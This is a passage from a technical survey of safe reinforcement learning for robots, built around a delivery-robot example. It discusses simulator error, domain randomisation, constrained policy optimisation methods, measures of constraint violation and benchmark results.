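The gradient formulas average over episodes that begin from the same distribution of starting states. In a simulator, one function call puts the robot back in the post room and the vase back on its table, but in a real corridor a person has to do it. If each of the delivery robot's 440 early collisions took five minutes to put right, the resets would take about 37 hours. Some damage is permanent, so the next episode starts from a different state.

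Some methods are also designed around free resets. For example, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), which trained a two-legged robot in simulation, used constraints as conditions for ending an episode. Tangri and Calliess note in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) that many working systems run continuously without resets while their dynamics change. The paper's safety guarantee does not yet cover such systems.

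The larger obstacle is the amount of experience required. Tomilin and colleagues trained every agent for 500 million steps, usually with ten runs per method and task. A physical robot taking 20 steps a second would need 289 days without a break for one run. By contrast, As and colleagues could simulate 200 million steps of PPO training in under an hour on a single graphics card. Günster concludes that model-free methods learn from countless unsafe interactions, which are feasible only in simulation.

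### The simulator is a dynamics model

A simulator is a dynamics model because it computes the next state from a state and an action. It is usually a detailed model, with masses, friction and motor strengths that an engineer had to enter. The learning algorithm calls the simulator without using its equations, just as it would try an action in a real corridor. Most projects therefore rely on an explicit dynamics model even though the algorithm itself doesn't need one.

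Errors in the simulator carry over to the policy trained in it. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm reaching for a lightbulb. A real barrier blocks the direct path down, but the simulator doesn't contain it. A policy can earn a high reward in simulation by moving straight down, which is dangerous on the real arm. The cost signal doesn't penalize this movement, because the simulated arm has no barrier to hit.

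A much smaller omission caused trouble in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation* (2026). In simulation, limiting horizontal displacement to 2 centimetres kept the force at the end of the arm below 30 newtons. The simulated gripper lacked a coupler that the real one has, so policies that did well in simulation could squeeze too hard on the hardware. The engineers tightened the limit to 1.5 and then 1 centimetre and trained for another 200,000 steps, which prevented mechanical damage. They had found the missing part and knew it was small, but most simulator errors are harder to locate.

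### Randomising the simulator

The usual precaution is domain randomisation, in which the designer draws uncertain quantities, such as friction or motor strength, from a range and trains the agent across many versions of the simulator. The policy then depends less on any single value being right. The constraint becomes an average over the versions, and As and colleagues show that this average can stay within budget even when some versions exceed it. Suppose the delivery robot trains on ten simulated floors and has 0.1 bumps per run on nine and 2.1 on the tenth, which is wet. Its average is 0.3, which exactly meets the budget. If the real floor resembles the wet one, the robot will bump into things seven times as often as allowed.

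Averaging is not the only weakness. As and colleagues construct a case in which every simulator is nearly right and the trained policy is still unsafe. The agent chooses once between two actions. Either may lead to a state that brings both reward and cost at every later step, or to a state that brings neither. With an error of five percentage points, the chances of reaching the costly state are:

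| | In every simulator | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 55% | 60% |
| Second action | 50% | 55% |

The budget allows 55 per cent. In the simulators, the first action stays within the budget and earns more than the second, so training selects the first action, but in reality only the second is safe. Drawing more simulators from this set cannot help, because they all share the same error.

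The same happened on hardware. As and colleagues trained policies with domain randomisation for a remote-controlled race car and for the Go1, then tested them in five trials on the car and ten on the Go1. The policies stayed within the budget in simulation but far exceeded it in reality. On the Go1, replacing the learning algorithm with PPO gave the same result.

Widening the range did not solve the problem either, at least for a simulated race car. The policy still exceeded the budget after transfer when As and colleagues extended the range of the car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. They had trained the policy on a simplified model of the car and tested it on one with tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics. Varying the throttle presumably could not make up for forces that the training model left out. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) also finds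 that extra randomisation makes a policy more robust but eventually slower, because it becomes too cautious.

Lowering the budget in simulation worked for the gripper but was not enough for the real race car. The car's costs fell but stayed over the limit, even with a training budget of zero, which the algorithm failed to meet during training. Another objection, from As and colleagues, is that a lower budget requires the same extra caution everywhere, including in states that the simulator models correctly.

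Their own method, SPiDR, puts the caution where the simulators disagree. It rests on a bound:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average one-step error

The one-step error is the distance between the simulated and the real distribution of next states, averaged over the states the policy visits in simulation. L measures how sharply expected future cost changes from one state to a nearby one. With γ = 0.99, the error is multiplied by 99L, so a small error at each step can use up the whole budget. Calculating the error requires data from the real system. SPiDR instead estimates it from the variance among the next states that several randomised simulators predict, and adds this variance, multiplied by a weight, to the cost. Policies trained this way met the budget on both machines.

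But disagreement can only reveal uncertainty about things that differ between the simulators. If every version lacks the barrier in front of the lightbulb, they will all predict a clear path. SPiDR's theory therefore assumes that the real system is close to the randomised ones. The weight must also be chosen, and As and colleagues recommend starting with a high weight and lowering it over trials on the real machine.

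### Checking a policy before it drives

Tangri and Calliess accept that the simulator may be wrong and test each new policy against real data before using it. Their method, Dejavu, requires an existing policy that already operates safely. It reweights that policy's recorded runs to estimate the new policy's cost. Each run's weight is the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the existing one. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so this step, like the policy gradient, needs no dynamics model.

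Suppose the delivery robot has been driving fast on 20 per cent of its runs, and a new policy would do so on 40 per cent. Each recorded fast run then counts double and each slow run counts 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. In 1,000 runs the old policy has about 4 collisions at high speed and 0.8 at low speed, so the estimate for the new policy is

(4 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1,000 = 0.0086

This estimate is under the budget of 0.01, and the new policy has not yet been run. The estimate could easily be too low by chance, so Dejavu calculates an upper confidence limit and deploys the policy only if that limit is within the budget. A thousand runs would be too few to approve a policy whose estimate is this close to the budget.

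A poor simulator makes Dejavu slower without weakening its guarantee, because bad candidates use up real data and then fail the test. In experiments, Tangri and Calliess set the permitted probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy at 10 per cent, and Dejavu stayed within that limit in three environments with deliberately optimistic simulators. The "real" systems were also programs, and in two of the three cases the method could use up to 10 million steps of their data. Tangri and Calliess name this need for data as the method's main limitation.

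The policy can also keep learning after transfer. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) explains that engineers usually freeze a policy at deployment because further learning is unstable and requires trying potentially unsafe actions. The paper reports that safe reinforcement learning let robots adapt to the real system with little risk. Learning after transfer requires a cost signal on the real robot.

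### Learning a model to save experience

Soft constraints can also be used with a dynamics model. An agent can learn one from its own experience and practise on the model's predictions, so that it learns more from each real step. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022) introduced LAMBDA, which does this for a CMDP. LAMBDA uses the model's estimated uncertainty to form an optimistic estimate of reward and a pessimistic estimate of cost, and it calculates gradients for both through the model. It met the cost budget on all six tasks of a Safety Gym test set and needed less experience than earlier methods.

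In *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024), As, Krause and Sukhija compared LAMBDA with a successor, CERL, and with the model-free Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). CERL trains several models, judges each policy by the one that predicts the highest cost, and adds a penalty that grows without limit as the predicted cost approaches the budget. On three navigation tasks, both model-based methods outperformed CPO after 5 million steps. But LAMBDA took about 1.5 million steps to get within the budget, roughly as long as CPO, while CERL stayed within it throughout. A learned model evidently doesn't make early training safe by itself. The paper attributes much of CERL's success to its optimiser, and acknowledges that its theoretical conditions are practically impossible to guarantee.

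### What the advantage amounts to

A designer who uses soft constraints does not have to write equations for how the people in the corridor move, or prove a bound on the error in those equations, as a conformant model would require. A soft method can still produce a useful policy with a simulator that has the wrong friction value or a learned model that nobody has checked.

Günster observes that engineers usually know a robot's own dynamics well and its environment poorly, so doing without a dynamics model mostly saves the work of modeling the environment. This is also where simulation helps least. To train the delivery robot in a simulator, the designer has to program simulated people, and the robot will learn to avoid people who behave as programmed. It can learn how real people behave only by driving among them, and every bump the cost signal records during that training is a bump into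 a real person.

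## How much unsafe behaviour does training involve?

The delivery robot had 440 collisions before the penalty slowed it down. A better algorithm could lower that number, but whether any algorithm could bring it to zero depends on what information the robot has before training starts.

### An action nobody has tried

Suppose the robot works in either building A or building B, and everything it has done so far would have turned out the same in both. Each building has a goods lift that would shorten the robot's trips, but the robot has never used it. The lift is harmless in building A, but in building B its doors crush whatever drives in.

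The robot cannot tell from its records which building it is in until it first enters the lift. Its learning rule uses only those records, so the probability q that it ever tries the lift is the same in both buildings. The robot is therefore wrecked with probability q in building B, and never uses a helpful shortcut with probability 1 − q in building A. These probabilities add up to 1, so no learning rule can make both zero.

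The argument fails if the robot has another source of information about the danger. A designer could forbid the lift, or the robot could assume that harm builds up gradually and treat a light knock from the doors as a warning. The robot could also use a dynamics model that covers the lift. Without any of these, an agent can learn about the danger only by encountering it.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) accept this conclusion for their own method in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*. They remark, without proof, that unsafe events during training are unavoidable because the method is model-free. Their theorems concern how much exposure to danger the learning requires.

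### One accident per danger

The simplest setting Castellano and colleagues study has a fixed list of actions, each with its own unknown probability of causing damage. An action counts as unsafe if that probability is above zero. The agent keeps trying actions and permanently drops any that causes damage. It never drops a safe action, and an unsafe action with damage probability μ lasts 1/μ tries on average. The expected number of times the agent takes unsafe actions, which the researchers call its exposure, is therefore at most the sum of 1/μ over all the unsafe actions.

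Suppose the delivery robot can choose among ten corridors, and two of them have a loose floor panel that tips it over on 2 per cent of passes. The robot stops using a corridor once it has fallen there. It drives through each bad corridor about 50 times before it falls, which makes 100 risky passes and two falls. If it picks at random among the corridors still in use, it needs about 250 runs to find one bad corridor and another 450 to find the other. If the panels tip it over on only 0.2 per cent of passes, the search takes ten times as long, but the robot still falls only twice.

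Two falls are far fewer than 440 collisions, but the rule works only where a completely safe choice exists. In the earlier example, even slow driving caused a collision on one run in a thousand. A robot that dropped each action after that action's first accident would soon have dropped both speeds and had to stay parked.

A safety requirement that tolerates some damage can take more accidents to learn than a strict one, because a single accident does not prove that an action is unacceptable. The agent has to see several accidents before it can tell a collision rate of 2 per cent from a permitted rate of 1 per cent. Castellano and colleagues therefore apply a statistical test to the evidence after every try. Making the test less likely to reject a safe action by mistake also makes it slower to reject an unsafe one.

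Harm may also come several steps after the action that made it inevitable. *Assured RL* (2020) handles this with a barrier function, which is zero for a state and action if the policy is certain to avoid damage from there and minus infinity otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) extends the function to runs that are allowed up to k units of damage. Castellano and colleagues report that an agent can learn such a barrier, and so identify every unsafe state-action pair, in a finite expected number of steps.

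These results are less reassuring for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. It never meets exactly the same situation twice, so one accident per unsafe situation could mean an unlimited number of accidents. To avoid this, it has to assume that similar situations carry similar risks, which is a kind of prior knowledge.

### Which dangers the agent has to learn

An agent does not need to learn about every danger. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) work out which dangers matter for a controller that has a fixed preferred action in each state and takes the allowed action closest to it. The task is to learn which actions to allow.

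Suppose the delivery robot's preferred speed for a corner is 1.5 metres per second, but it crashes at any speed above 1.0. The best safe choice is 1.0, which is 0.5 away from the preferred speed. The robot must therefore learn to exclude speeds above 1.0 and up to 2.0, because each is at least as close to the preferred speed as 1.0 is. It can still misclassify 3 metres per second as safe, since it would never choose that speed.

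Massiani and colleagues define the critical set as the dangerous actions that are at least this close to the preferred one. They prove that a constraint which permits the best safe actions produces the best safe controller if and only if it excludes the whole critical set. The proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The theorem leaves open how the agent comes to exclude those actions, so it is not an impossibility theorem. An agent that follows its preferences will keep trying actions in the critical set until it has learned to exclude them.

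They tested this on a simulated hovercraft with one state variable and one control. In 20 episodes of at most ten steps, the agent failed four times, the last time in episode 15. Its final actions differed from the best safe ones by 2 per cent of the control range on average, although it still wrongly ruled out 43 per cent of the safe combinations of state and action. A cautious initial estimate of what was safe helped keep the number of failures low, as did a statistical model that applied what the agent learned from each failure to similar states and actions.

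Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) introduced the learning method in *A Learnable Safety Measure*. They say that safety can be guaranteed only once learning is complete, but they found that using the unfinished estimate during learning already reduces failures greatly.

The theorem requires fixed preferences, but a reinforcement learning agent begins to favour actions it used to ignore as it gets better at its task, so the critical set changes. For example, once the delivery robot learns to steer well at high speed, it could get into dangerous situations at corners that it previously lacked the skill to reach. Massiani and colleagues leave open how much extra exploration these changes require.

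### Ways of counting violations

When Ray and colleagues introduced Safety Gym in 2019, they proposed measuring safety during training by the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a cost rate of 0.05 means that 5 per cent of the agent's training steps were unsafe.

The cost rate does not record how those steps were spread out. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* adds a measure of the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps. For each episode, it divides the length of that stretch by the episode's length. It then takes the highest value in each batch and averages these over batches, separately for the early, middle and late thirds of training. The published figures use only the worst tenth of the batches in each third.

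The two measures can rank algorithms in opposite orders. On a task in which a simulated robot circles inside a boundary, a Lagrangian method built on TRPO had a cost rate of 0.17, and one built on the algorithm SAC had 0.33. But in the middle third of training, the worst unsafe stretches took up 77 per cent of an episode for the TRPO version and 26 per cent for the SAC version. The SAC agent broke the rule more often but returned to safety sooner. Which is preferable depends on the harm. Brief speeding is easy to forgive, and a motor may survive a short overload but burn out in a long one.

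Low values of the new measure, the longest unsafe stretch, can also mislead. On three simpler tasks, the TRPO agent drove straight through the forbidden zone in every episode. It scored well because it took the shortest route, but its cost stayed at almost twice the limit. Average cost per episode can mislead because an agent that falls over early has less time to accumulate cost. In the first third of training on a hopping task, the TRPO agent looked safer than another agent by cost per episode but less safe by its longest unsafe stretch.

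Two of the algorithms tested, the Lagrangian version of TRPO and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), learn only from fresh data. Their longest stretches of unsafe behaviour usually shortened during training, so the most dangerous exploration came early. SAC and its relatives, which also reuse old data, showed no such trend. All these figures are averages of three runs, so small differences are unreliable.

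### The CRAX benchmark

Tomilin and colleagues provide a larger body of evidence with the CRAX benchmark. Its eight tasks at three levels of difficulty make 24 cases, and the full results cover eight methods, including four that have not come up so far or only briefly:

- P3O adds a penalty to PPO and makes it heavier whenever the agent exceeds its budget.
- FOCOPS keeps each new policy close to the previous one while it limits expected cost.
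- CRPO takes a step towards higher reward when the agent is within budget and a step towards lower cost when it is not.
- PPO-Sauté tells the agent how much of its budget is left.

| Method | Cases within budget, out of 24 | Final cost in the other cases |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 (96%) | 25.3 |
| FOCOPS | 20 (83%) | 25.1 to 32.5 |
| PPO with PID | 19 (79%) | 25.2 to 26.5 |
| P3O | 17 (71%) | 25.2 to 29.0 |
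| CRPO | 14 (58%) | 25.0 to 36.3 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 12 (50%) | 33.8 to 418.0 |
| PPO-Sauté | 6 (25%) | 35.1 to 480.5 |
| PPO, no constraint | 3 (12%) | 36.7 to 1,244.7 |

The percentages exaggerate the differences among the top five methods. Only a cost below the budget of 25 counts as safe, and most of their failures exceeded it by a point or two. The PID version's five failures were all within 1.5 of the budget, so its lower score is weak evidence that it is less safe than PPO-Lagrangian. Where a fixed penalty failed, its cost was far over the budget.

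These are costs at the end of training. For four of the methods, Tomilin and colleagues also measured what happened on the way, at the easiest level. Their cumulative violation is

(1 / (d (T₁ − T₀))) ∫ max( C(t) − d, 0 ) dt

where C(t) is the average cost per episode after t steps, d is the budget, and training runs from T₀ to T₁. A value of 0 means that the average cost never rose above the budget, and a value of 1 means that the excess, averaged over training, was as large as the budget itself.

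In the Humanoid Velocity task, a simulated human figure has to walk forward without exceeding a speed limit. PPO-Lagrangian, the PID version, P3O and FOCOPS all ended within the budget, with costs between 3 and 19, but all except FOCOPS exceeded it during training. P3O's cumulative violation was above 1, so its average excess was more than 25 per episode. Training ran for 500 million steps, with at most 2,000 steps per episode, so there were at least 250,000 episodes and P3O's total excess was more than six million units of cost.

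FOCOPS avoided the excess but barely learned to walk, with a final reward of 228 compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian. As with the robot and the goods lift, an agent that takes few risks learns little. P3O, by contrast, had the highest average score for learning quickly and the largest cumulative violation on all but one task.

Violations varied as much between tasks as between methods. On two tasks no method exceeded the budget, because even PPO without a constraint ended below 25. When the task was to push a block or move in a circle, every method had noticeable violations. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the agent must discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them.

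The PID version had less cumulative violation than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method violated the constraint. This supports Stooke and colleagues' claim that the correction reduces overshoot, although the final costs alone seemed to contradict it.

Cumulative violation counts only cost above the budget. With a budget of 25, an agent with a cost of exactly 25 in each of 250,000 episodes would score 0, despite a total cost of more than six million, all of which the cost rate would include. Cumulative violation is also the same for a cost of 525 during the first twentieth of training, followed by costs within budget, as for a cost of 50 throughout. Episodes under budget do not offset those over it. Once the delivery robot alternates between fast and slow batches, it averages exactly its permitted 0.01 collisions per run but still has a cumulative violation of 0.47, because nine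 batches in nineteen run at twice the budget.

### Keeping every update within the budget

A Lagrangian method reacts to violations only after they happen. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, which tries to prevent them by predicting the cost of a new policy before adopting it. CPO was the first general method of its kind with a guarantee about every policy during training.

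The prediction uses advantages. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the extra future cost of taking action a in state s, compared with what the current policy would incur from there on average. The reward advantage A_R is the same thing for reward. An algorithm can estimate both from runs of the current policy, without a dynamics model. At each update CPO solves

maximise E[ A_R(s, a) ]

subject to J_C(πₖ) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

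πₖ is the current policy and π the candidate. The averages are over the states that πₖ visits and the actions that π would take in them. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and the policies with D below δ form the trust region. CPO needs this limit because a very different policy would visit different states, which the current data barely cover.

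Suppose the delivery robot drives fast on 30 per cent of its runs and has 0.0067 collisions per run, against a budget of 0.01. Under CPO with δ = 0.01, one update can raise the share of fast runs to about 37 per cent and the next to about 43 per cent. The third would raise it to 50 per cent, but the cost constraint stops it at 47.4 per cent, the best mixture. If its estimates are exact, the robot never exceeds its budget, but the budget still allows up to ten collisions per thousand runs.

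In a task with many states the prediction is only approximate. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far the true cost can exceed the budget after one update:

J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

The quantity ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any single state, from letting the new policy choose the next action. *Revisiting Safe Exploration* uses γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 for CPO, which makes the permitted excess about 1,400 × ε. If ε is 0.02 expected collisions, the guarantee allows an excess of 28 collisions per episode. When each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 100, so once ε reaches about 0.07 the bound no longer excludes any possible cost.

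A smaller trust region would tighten the bound, but δ would have to be almost 800 times smaller to limit the excess to 1 in this example. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that is guaranteed to keep the policy within the budget if it starts there, but they don't use it because its steps would be too small in practice.

### Estimation error

The bound also assumes exact values for the current cost and the advantages, but CPO estimates them from a batch of runs. Suppose the delivery robot's true rate has risen to 0.012 collisions per run. About one in three batches of 1,000 runs will still contain ten collisions or fewer, and CPO will then treat the policy as within budget. For a neural network, CPO also replaces the cost constraint with a linear approximation. A final check shortens any step that breaks the constraint, but it relies on the same estimates.

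Untried actions are a more basic problem for CPO. If the robot has never entered the goods lift, its data contain no cost for doing so, and CPO does not steer it away. The trust region only keeps the probability of entering from rising quickly. CPO's guarantee also depends on the true ε, which may be enormous, and the robot cannot calculate it without knowing what the lift would do. The argument from ignorance therefore still applies to CPO.

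Achiam and colleagues allow for such errors. When a policy exceeds the cost limit by so much that no permitted update would satisfy the constraint, CPO temporarily stops optimizing reward and only lowers cost. In most of their experiments, they also add a safety margin by increasing the cost according to the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. A learned model predicts this probability, so this version of CPO does rely on some prediction of future states.

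"Constrained Policy Optimization" compared its method, CPO, with a Lagrangian method that used the same trust region. Simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and kept it near there, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or overcorrected. With a four-legged robot, the Lagrangian method stayed roughly within the limit until about update 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose faster than the penalty could adjust. The new skill had made new violations attractive, which is the danger of a moving critical set.

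Later comparisons are less favourable to CPO. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration*, CPO had a lower cost rate than the Lagrangian version of TRPO on all seven tasks, often by half or more, but its final policy exceeded the cost limit on four of them. On the task of reaching goals among hazards, its average cost was 42.6 against a limit of 25, and it earned almost no reward. Ray and colleagues had also found that Lagrangian methods did better than CPO in Safety Gym. The evidence suggests that CPO reduces violations during training, but not that its guarantee still holds under the approximations.

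*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) handles updates where CPO finds no permissible step. It optimises for reward, then projects the policy back to one that satisfies the constraint, so every update has a solution. The paper reports results at least as good as those of earlier methods on both reward and cost.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, argue against strict safety limits early in training. In their example, a robot that avoids collisions from the start may settle on a long detour around the obstacles and never discover the direct route to its goal. If it ignores collisions at first, it can find that route and then learn to steer around the obstacles along it. Their version of CPO therefore begins with an extra allowance for unsafe behaviour, which shrinks almost to zero by the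 end of training. They report higher rewards than the methods they compared it with, under the same final limit on unsafe behaviour. They ran their tests in simulators, where the additional early collisions did no damage.

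## How safe is the policy after training?

Suppose the delivery robot has finished training and stays within its budget. This time the cost signal is the repair bill for each run in euros, and the budget is an average of 10 per run. One policy scuffs a skirting board on every run, which costs 10 euros each time. Another completes 999 runs without damage and then drives through a glass wall on the next, which costs 10,000 euros. Both average 10 euros per run, so a method that measures only expected cost can't distinguish between them.

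A budget does limit how often large bills can occur. If C is the cost of a run and is never negative, then

Pr( C ≥ x ) ≤ d / x

With d = 10, at most one run in 100 can cost 1,000 euros or more, and at most one in 1,000 can cost 10,000 or more. The glass-wall policy is exactly at the second limit, so a hundred test runs would show no damage about nine times in ten.

The average is also taken over all the places where episodes start, so it can hide a high cost from one of them. If nine runs in ten start in the post room and cost nothing, while the rest start in the loading bay and cost 100 euros each, the average is still 10 euros. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the budget with a probabilistic constraint that must hold for each starting state separately.

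### Safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones

Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, give a starker example. Their cost g is positive when an action breaks the constraint and negative when it leaves room to spare. They compare two ways of totalling it over all steps h of all episodes k:

soft violation = max( 0, Σₖ Σₕ g )

hard violation = Σₖ Σₕ max( 0, g )

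Suppose each episode has one step, and g alternates between −1 and +1 over 100 episodes. The soft violation is 0, although half the episodes break the constraint. The hard violation is 50.

Using costs that are never negative doesn't fully solve the problem, because runs under a positive budget can still cancel out runs over it. If the robot's runs alternate between 0 and 20 euros, they average 10 and meet a budget of 10. The usual update for the Lagrange multiplier λ allows the same cancellation.

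Wei and colleagues replace this update with one in which the penalty weight never falls. Each violation raises the weight, and its minimum rises with every episode. They prove that the total hard violation then grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. With a hundred times as many episodes, this bound grows roughly tenfold, so the bound on the average violation per episode keeps falling. They also show that no algorithm can improve on the square root. The strongest form of the result covers problems in which transitions, rewards and costs are linear in a known set of features. Neural network policies have no such guarantee.

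### Why agents use up their budget

If a policy is under budget and a riskier policy earns more reward, the agent can use the riskier one on a small share of its runs, gain reward and stay within budget. The best policy therefore uses its whole budget, unless the policy with the highest reward overall is already within it.

*SB-TRPO* shows the effect on individual episodes. It trained four earlier methods with a limit of 0 and again with a limit of 15, then measured the share of episodes without any violation. Among these methods, RCPO is an early Lagrangian method, and C-TRPO is a relative of Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) that reshapes the trust region to exclude unsafe policies. In Car Circle, a simulated car has to circle inside a boundary, and in Swimmer Velocity, a simulated swimmer has to move forward below a speed limit.

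| Method | Car Circle, limit 0 | Car Circle, limit 15 | Swimmer Velocity, limit 0 | Swimmer Velocity, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% | 44% | 33% | 0% |
| CPO | 99% | 54% | 99% | 0.1% |
| RCPO | 90% | 61% | 67% | 0% |
| C-TRPO | 97% | 69% | 97% | 0.9% |

With an allowance of 15, the swimmer broke the speed limit in almost every episode. The paper concludes that on easier tasks like these, the agents used the allowance without earning substantially more reward. That conclusion seems too strong for CPO on Car Circle. Its average reward, counting unsafe episodes as zero, rose from 0.96 with an allowance of zero to 8.3 with the larger allowance. CPO had barely learned the task when the allowance was zero.

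The same pattern appears in games. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) built *HASARD*, a benchmark based on the video game Doom's engine, in which agents see only what a player would see on screen. Raising or lowering the cost limit moved PPO-Lagrangian's final cost in the same direction, and tighter limits led to lower rewards.

### Setting the budget to zero

A budget of zero (d = 0) allows no cost, but it causes trouble for the usual algorithms. Measured cost can never be below the budget, so the ordinary Lagrangian update can raise λ but never lower it. If λ starts low, the agent may stay unsafe for a long time, and if λ climbs too high, the agent stays overcautious.

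With a limit of zero, CPO can spend much of its training only lowering cost and ignoring reward. *SB-TRPO* illustrates the lasting harm with a small decision problem, adapted here to the delivery robot. At a junction, the robot either enters a corridor or stays where it is. Inside the corridor it can drive slowly, which is safe and completes the delivery, or fast, which may cause a collision. The best policy is to always enter and drive slowly. But an untrained robot sometimes drives fast, so entering adds to its expected cost, and CPO never makes entering more likely. A robot that starts out entering on 30 per cent of its runs can therefore never earn more than 30 per cent of the available reward.

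The method that *SB-TRPO* proposes, which has the same name, asks for only part of the possible reduction in cost at each update:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ J_C(πₖ) − β ( J_C(πₖ) − c* ) and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

Here c* is the lowest cost that any policy in the trust region can achieve, and β, the safety bias, is 0.75 in the main experiments. Suppose the robot has 0.020 collisions per run and could get down to 0.012 in one update. It must then remove three quarters of the difference, reaching 0.014, and can use the remaining freedom to increase its reward. With β = 1, the method becomes CPO.

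In practice, the algorithm calculates one step that raises reward as much as possible and another that lowers cost as much as possible, then mixes them. If the reward step would add 0.004 collisions and the cost step would remove 0.008, a mixture of five-sixths cost step and one-sixth reward step removes the required 0.006. The algorithm estimates these steps and their effects from sampled runs, without a dynamics model. The paper proves that, with finitely many states and actions and exact calculations, cost converges to the lowest achievable value and, if β is below 1, reward converges to the best available at that cost.

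### What a zero budget achieved

*SB-TRPO* compared the method with ten earlier ones, whose limits were set to zero, on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. Each agent trained for 20 million steps, with five runs per method and task. The agent has to move a box in the Push tasks and reach a target in the Goal tasks, with hazards present in both.

| Task | SB-TRPO: episodes without violation | SB-TRPO: reward | SB-TRPO: cost | CPO: episodes without violation | CPO: reward | PPO-Lagrangian: episodes without violation | PPO-Lagrangian: reward |
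|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99% | 7.5 | 0.28 | 99% | 0.96 | 86% | 8.7 |
| Point Push | 79% | 0.43 | 8.0 | 77% | −1.6 | 59% | −0.47 |
| Car Push | 71% | 0.53 | 14 | 93% | −1.4 | 65% | −0.2 |
| Point Goal | 68% | 2.4 | 18 | 86% | −1.5 | 47% | 2.8 |
| Car Goal | 66% | 2.1 | 18 | 82% | −0.89 | 45% | 2.6 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100% | 860 | 0.0003 | 100% | 880 | 58% | 890 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98% | 49 | 0.87 | 99% | −3.8 | 57% | 40 |

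SB-TRPO combined safety with useful behaviour better than most of the other methods. CPO was often at least as safe, but mainly because it did little. Its car shuttled back and forth near the centre of the circle, and its swimmer sometimes moved backwards. But on the hopping task, CPO did as well as SB-TRPO. The comparison may favour SB-TRPO somewhat, because the researchers chose its safety bias after trying values from 0.6 to 0.9, while the older methods ran on a software library's default settings.

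Even so, about a third of SB-TRPO's episodes on the Goal tasks contained a violation. Average cost understates how bad these episodes were. On Point Goal, the average over all episodes was 18, but only 32 per cent of episodes had any cost, so those averaged about 56. The overall average would still satisfy the limit of 25 commonly used for Safety Gymnasium. No method avoided violations in more than 89 per cent of episodes on either Goal task, and the safest one, C-TRPO, had negative rewards on both.

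The researchers attribute the remaining violations partly to sparse costs. On these tasks the agent incurs a cost only when it touches a hazard, so it learns little from a near miss. Random variation between batches also contributes. The car in Car Circle sometimes became unsafe again after reaching almost zero cost, because the update does not account for how close a safe policy is to becoming unsafe. The researchers recommend adding safeguards when deploying the policy.

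### When one mistake ends the episode

HASARD includes a version in which the budget is zero and violations have drastic consequences. Stepping on lava kills the agent and ends the episode, for example, and picking up too many weapons makes the agent drop all of them. On the easiest level, PPO-Lagrangian earned the following rewards in the two versions:

| Task | Reward with a positive budget | Reward with a zero budget |
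|---|---|---|
| Deliver weapons without carrying too much | 7.51 | 0.01 |
| Collect items without touching lava | 42.40 | 1.15 |
| Collect health items and avoid poison | 36.37 | 0.01 |
| Shoot targets without harming bystanders | 29.09 | 0.15 |
| Climb down a cave without injury | 147.24 | 194.4 |
| Detonate barrels without harming anyone | 21.49 | 0.03 |

On five of the six tasks, the agent gave up almost all of its reward, and on four of those it still incurred some cost. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the penalties deterred the agent from exploring. They suggest gradually lowering the budget to zero, but leave this for future work.

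The cave is the exception. They write that the agent learned to reach the bottom without falling once, though its average cost of 0.65 implies that some falls remained. Its reward was about five times that of an agent trained without a cost signal, which jumped at the start and ended the episode. In the weapons task, an agent without a cost signal learned to avoid heavy weapons, because it lost everything it had collected when it overloaded. Agents seem to learn to meet a zero budget most easily when the unsafe behaviour also ruins the task.

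### A penalty large enough to make the best policy safe

A very large fixed penalty for failure can also express "never unsafe". In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that under certain conditions a finite penalty is enough, and any larger one also works. Every optimal policy then never fails from any state where failure can be avoided forever, and it achieves the highest return possible for a safe policy.

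To see why, suppose the delivery robot drives down a ramp towards a staircase. Above a certain speed it can no longer stop in time, even though it has not fallen yet. Massiani and colleagues call the set of states from which the robot can still avoid failure for ever the viability kernel. Outside it, the robot must fail within some number of steps T. If the reward per step is at most R and failure has a penalty of p, the value of any state outside the kernel is at most

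R (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) − p γ^T

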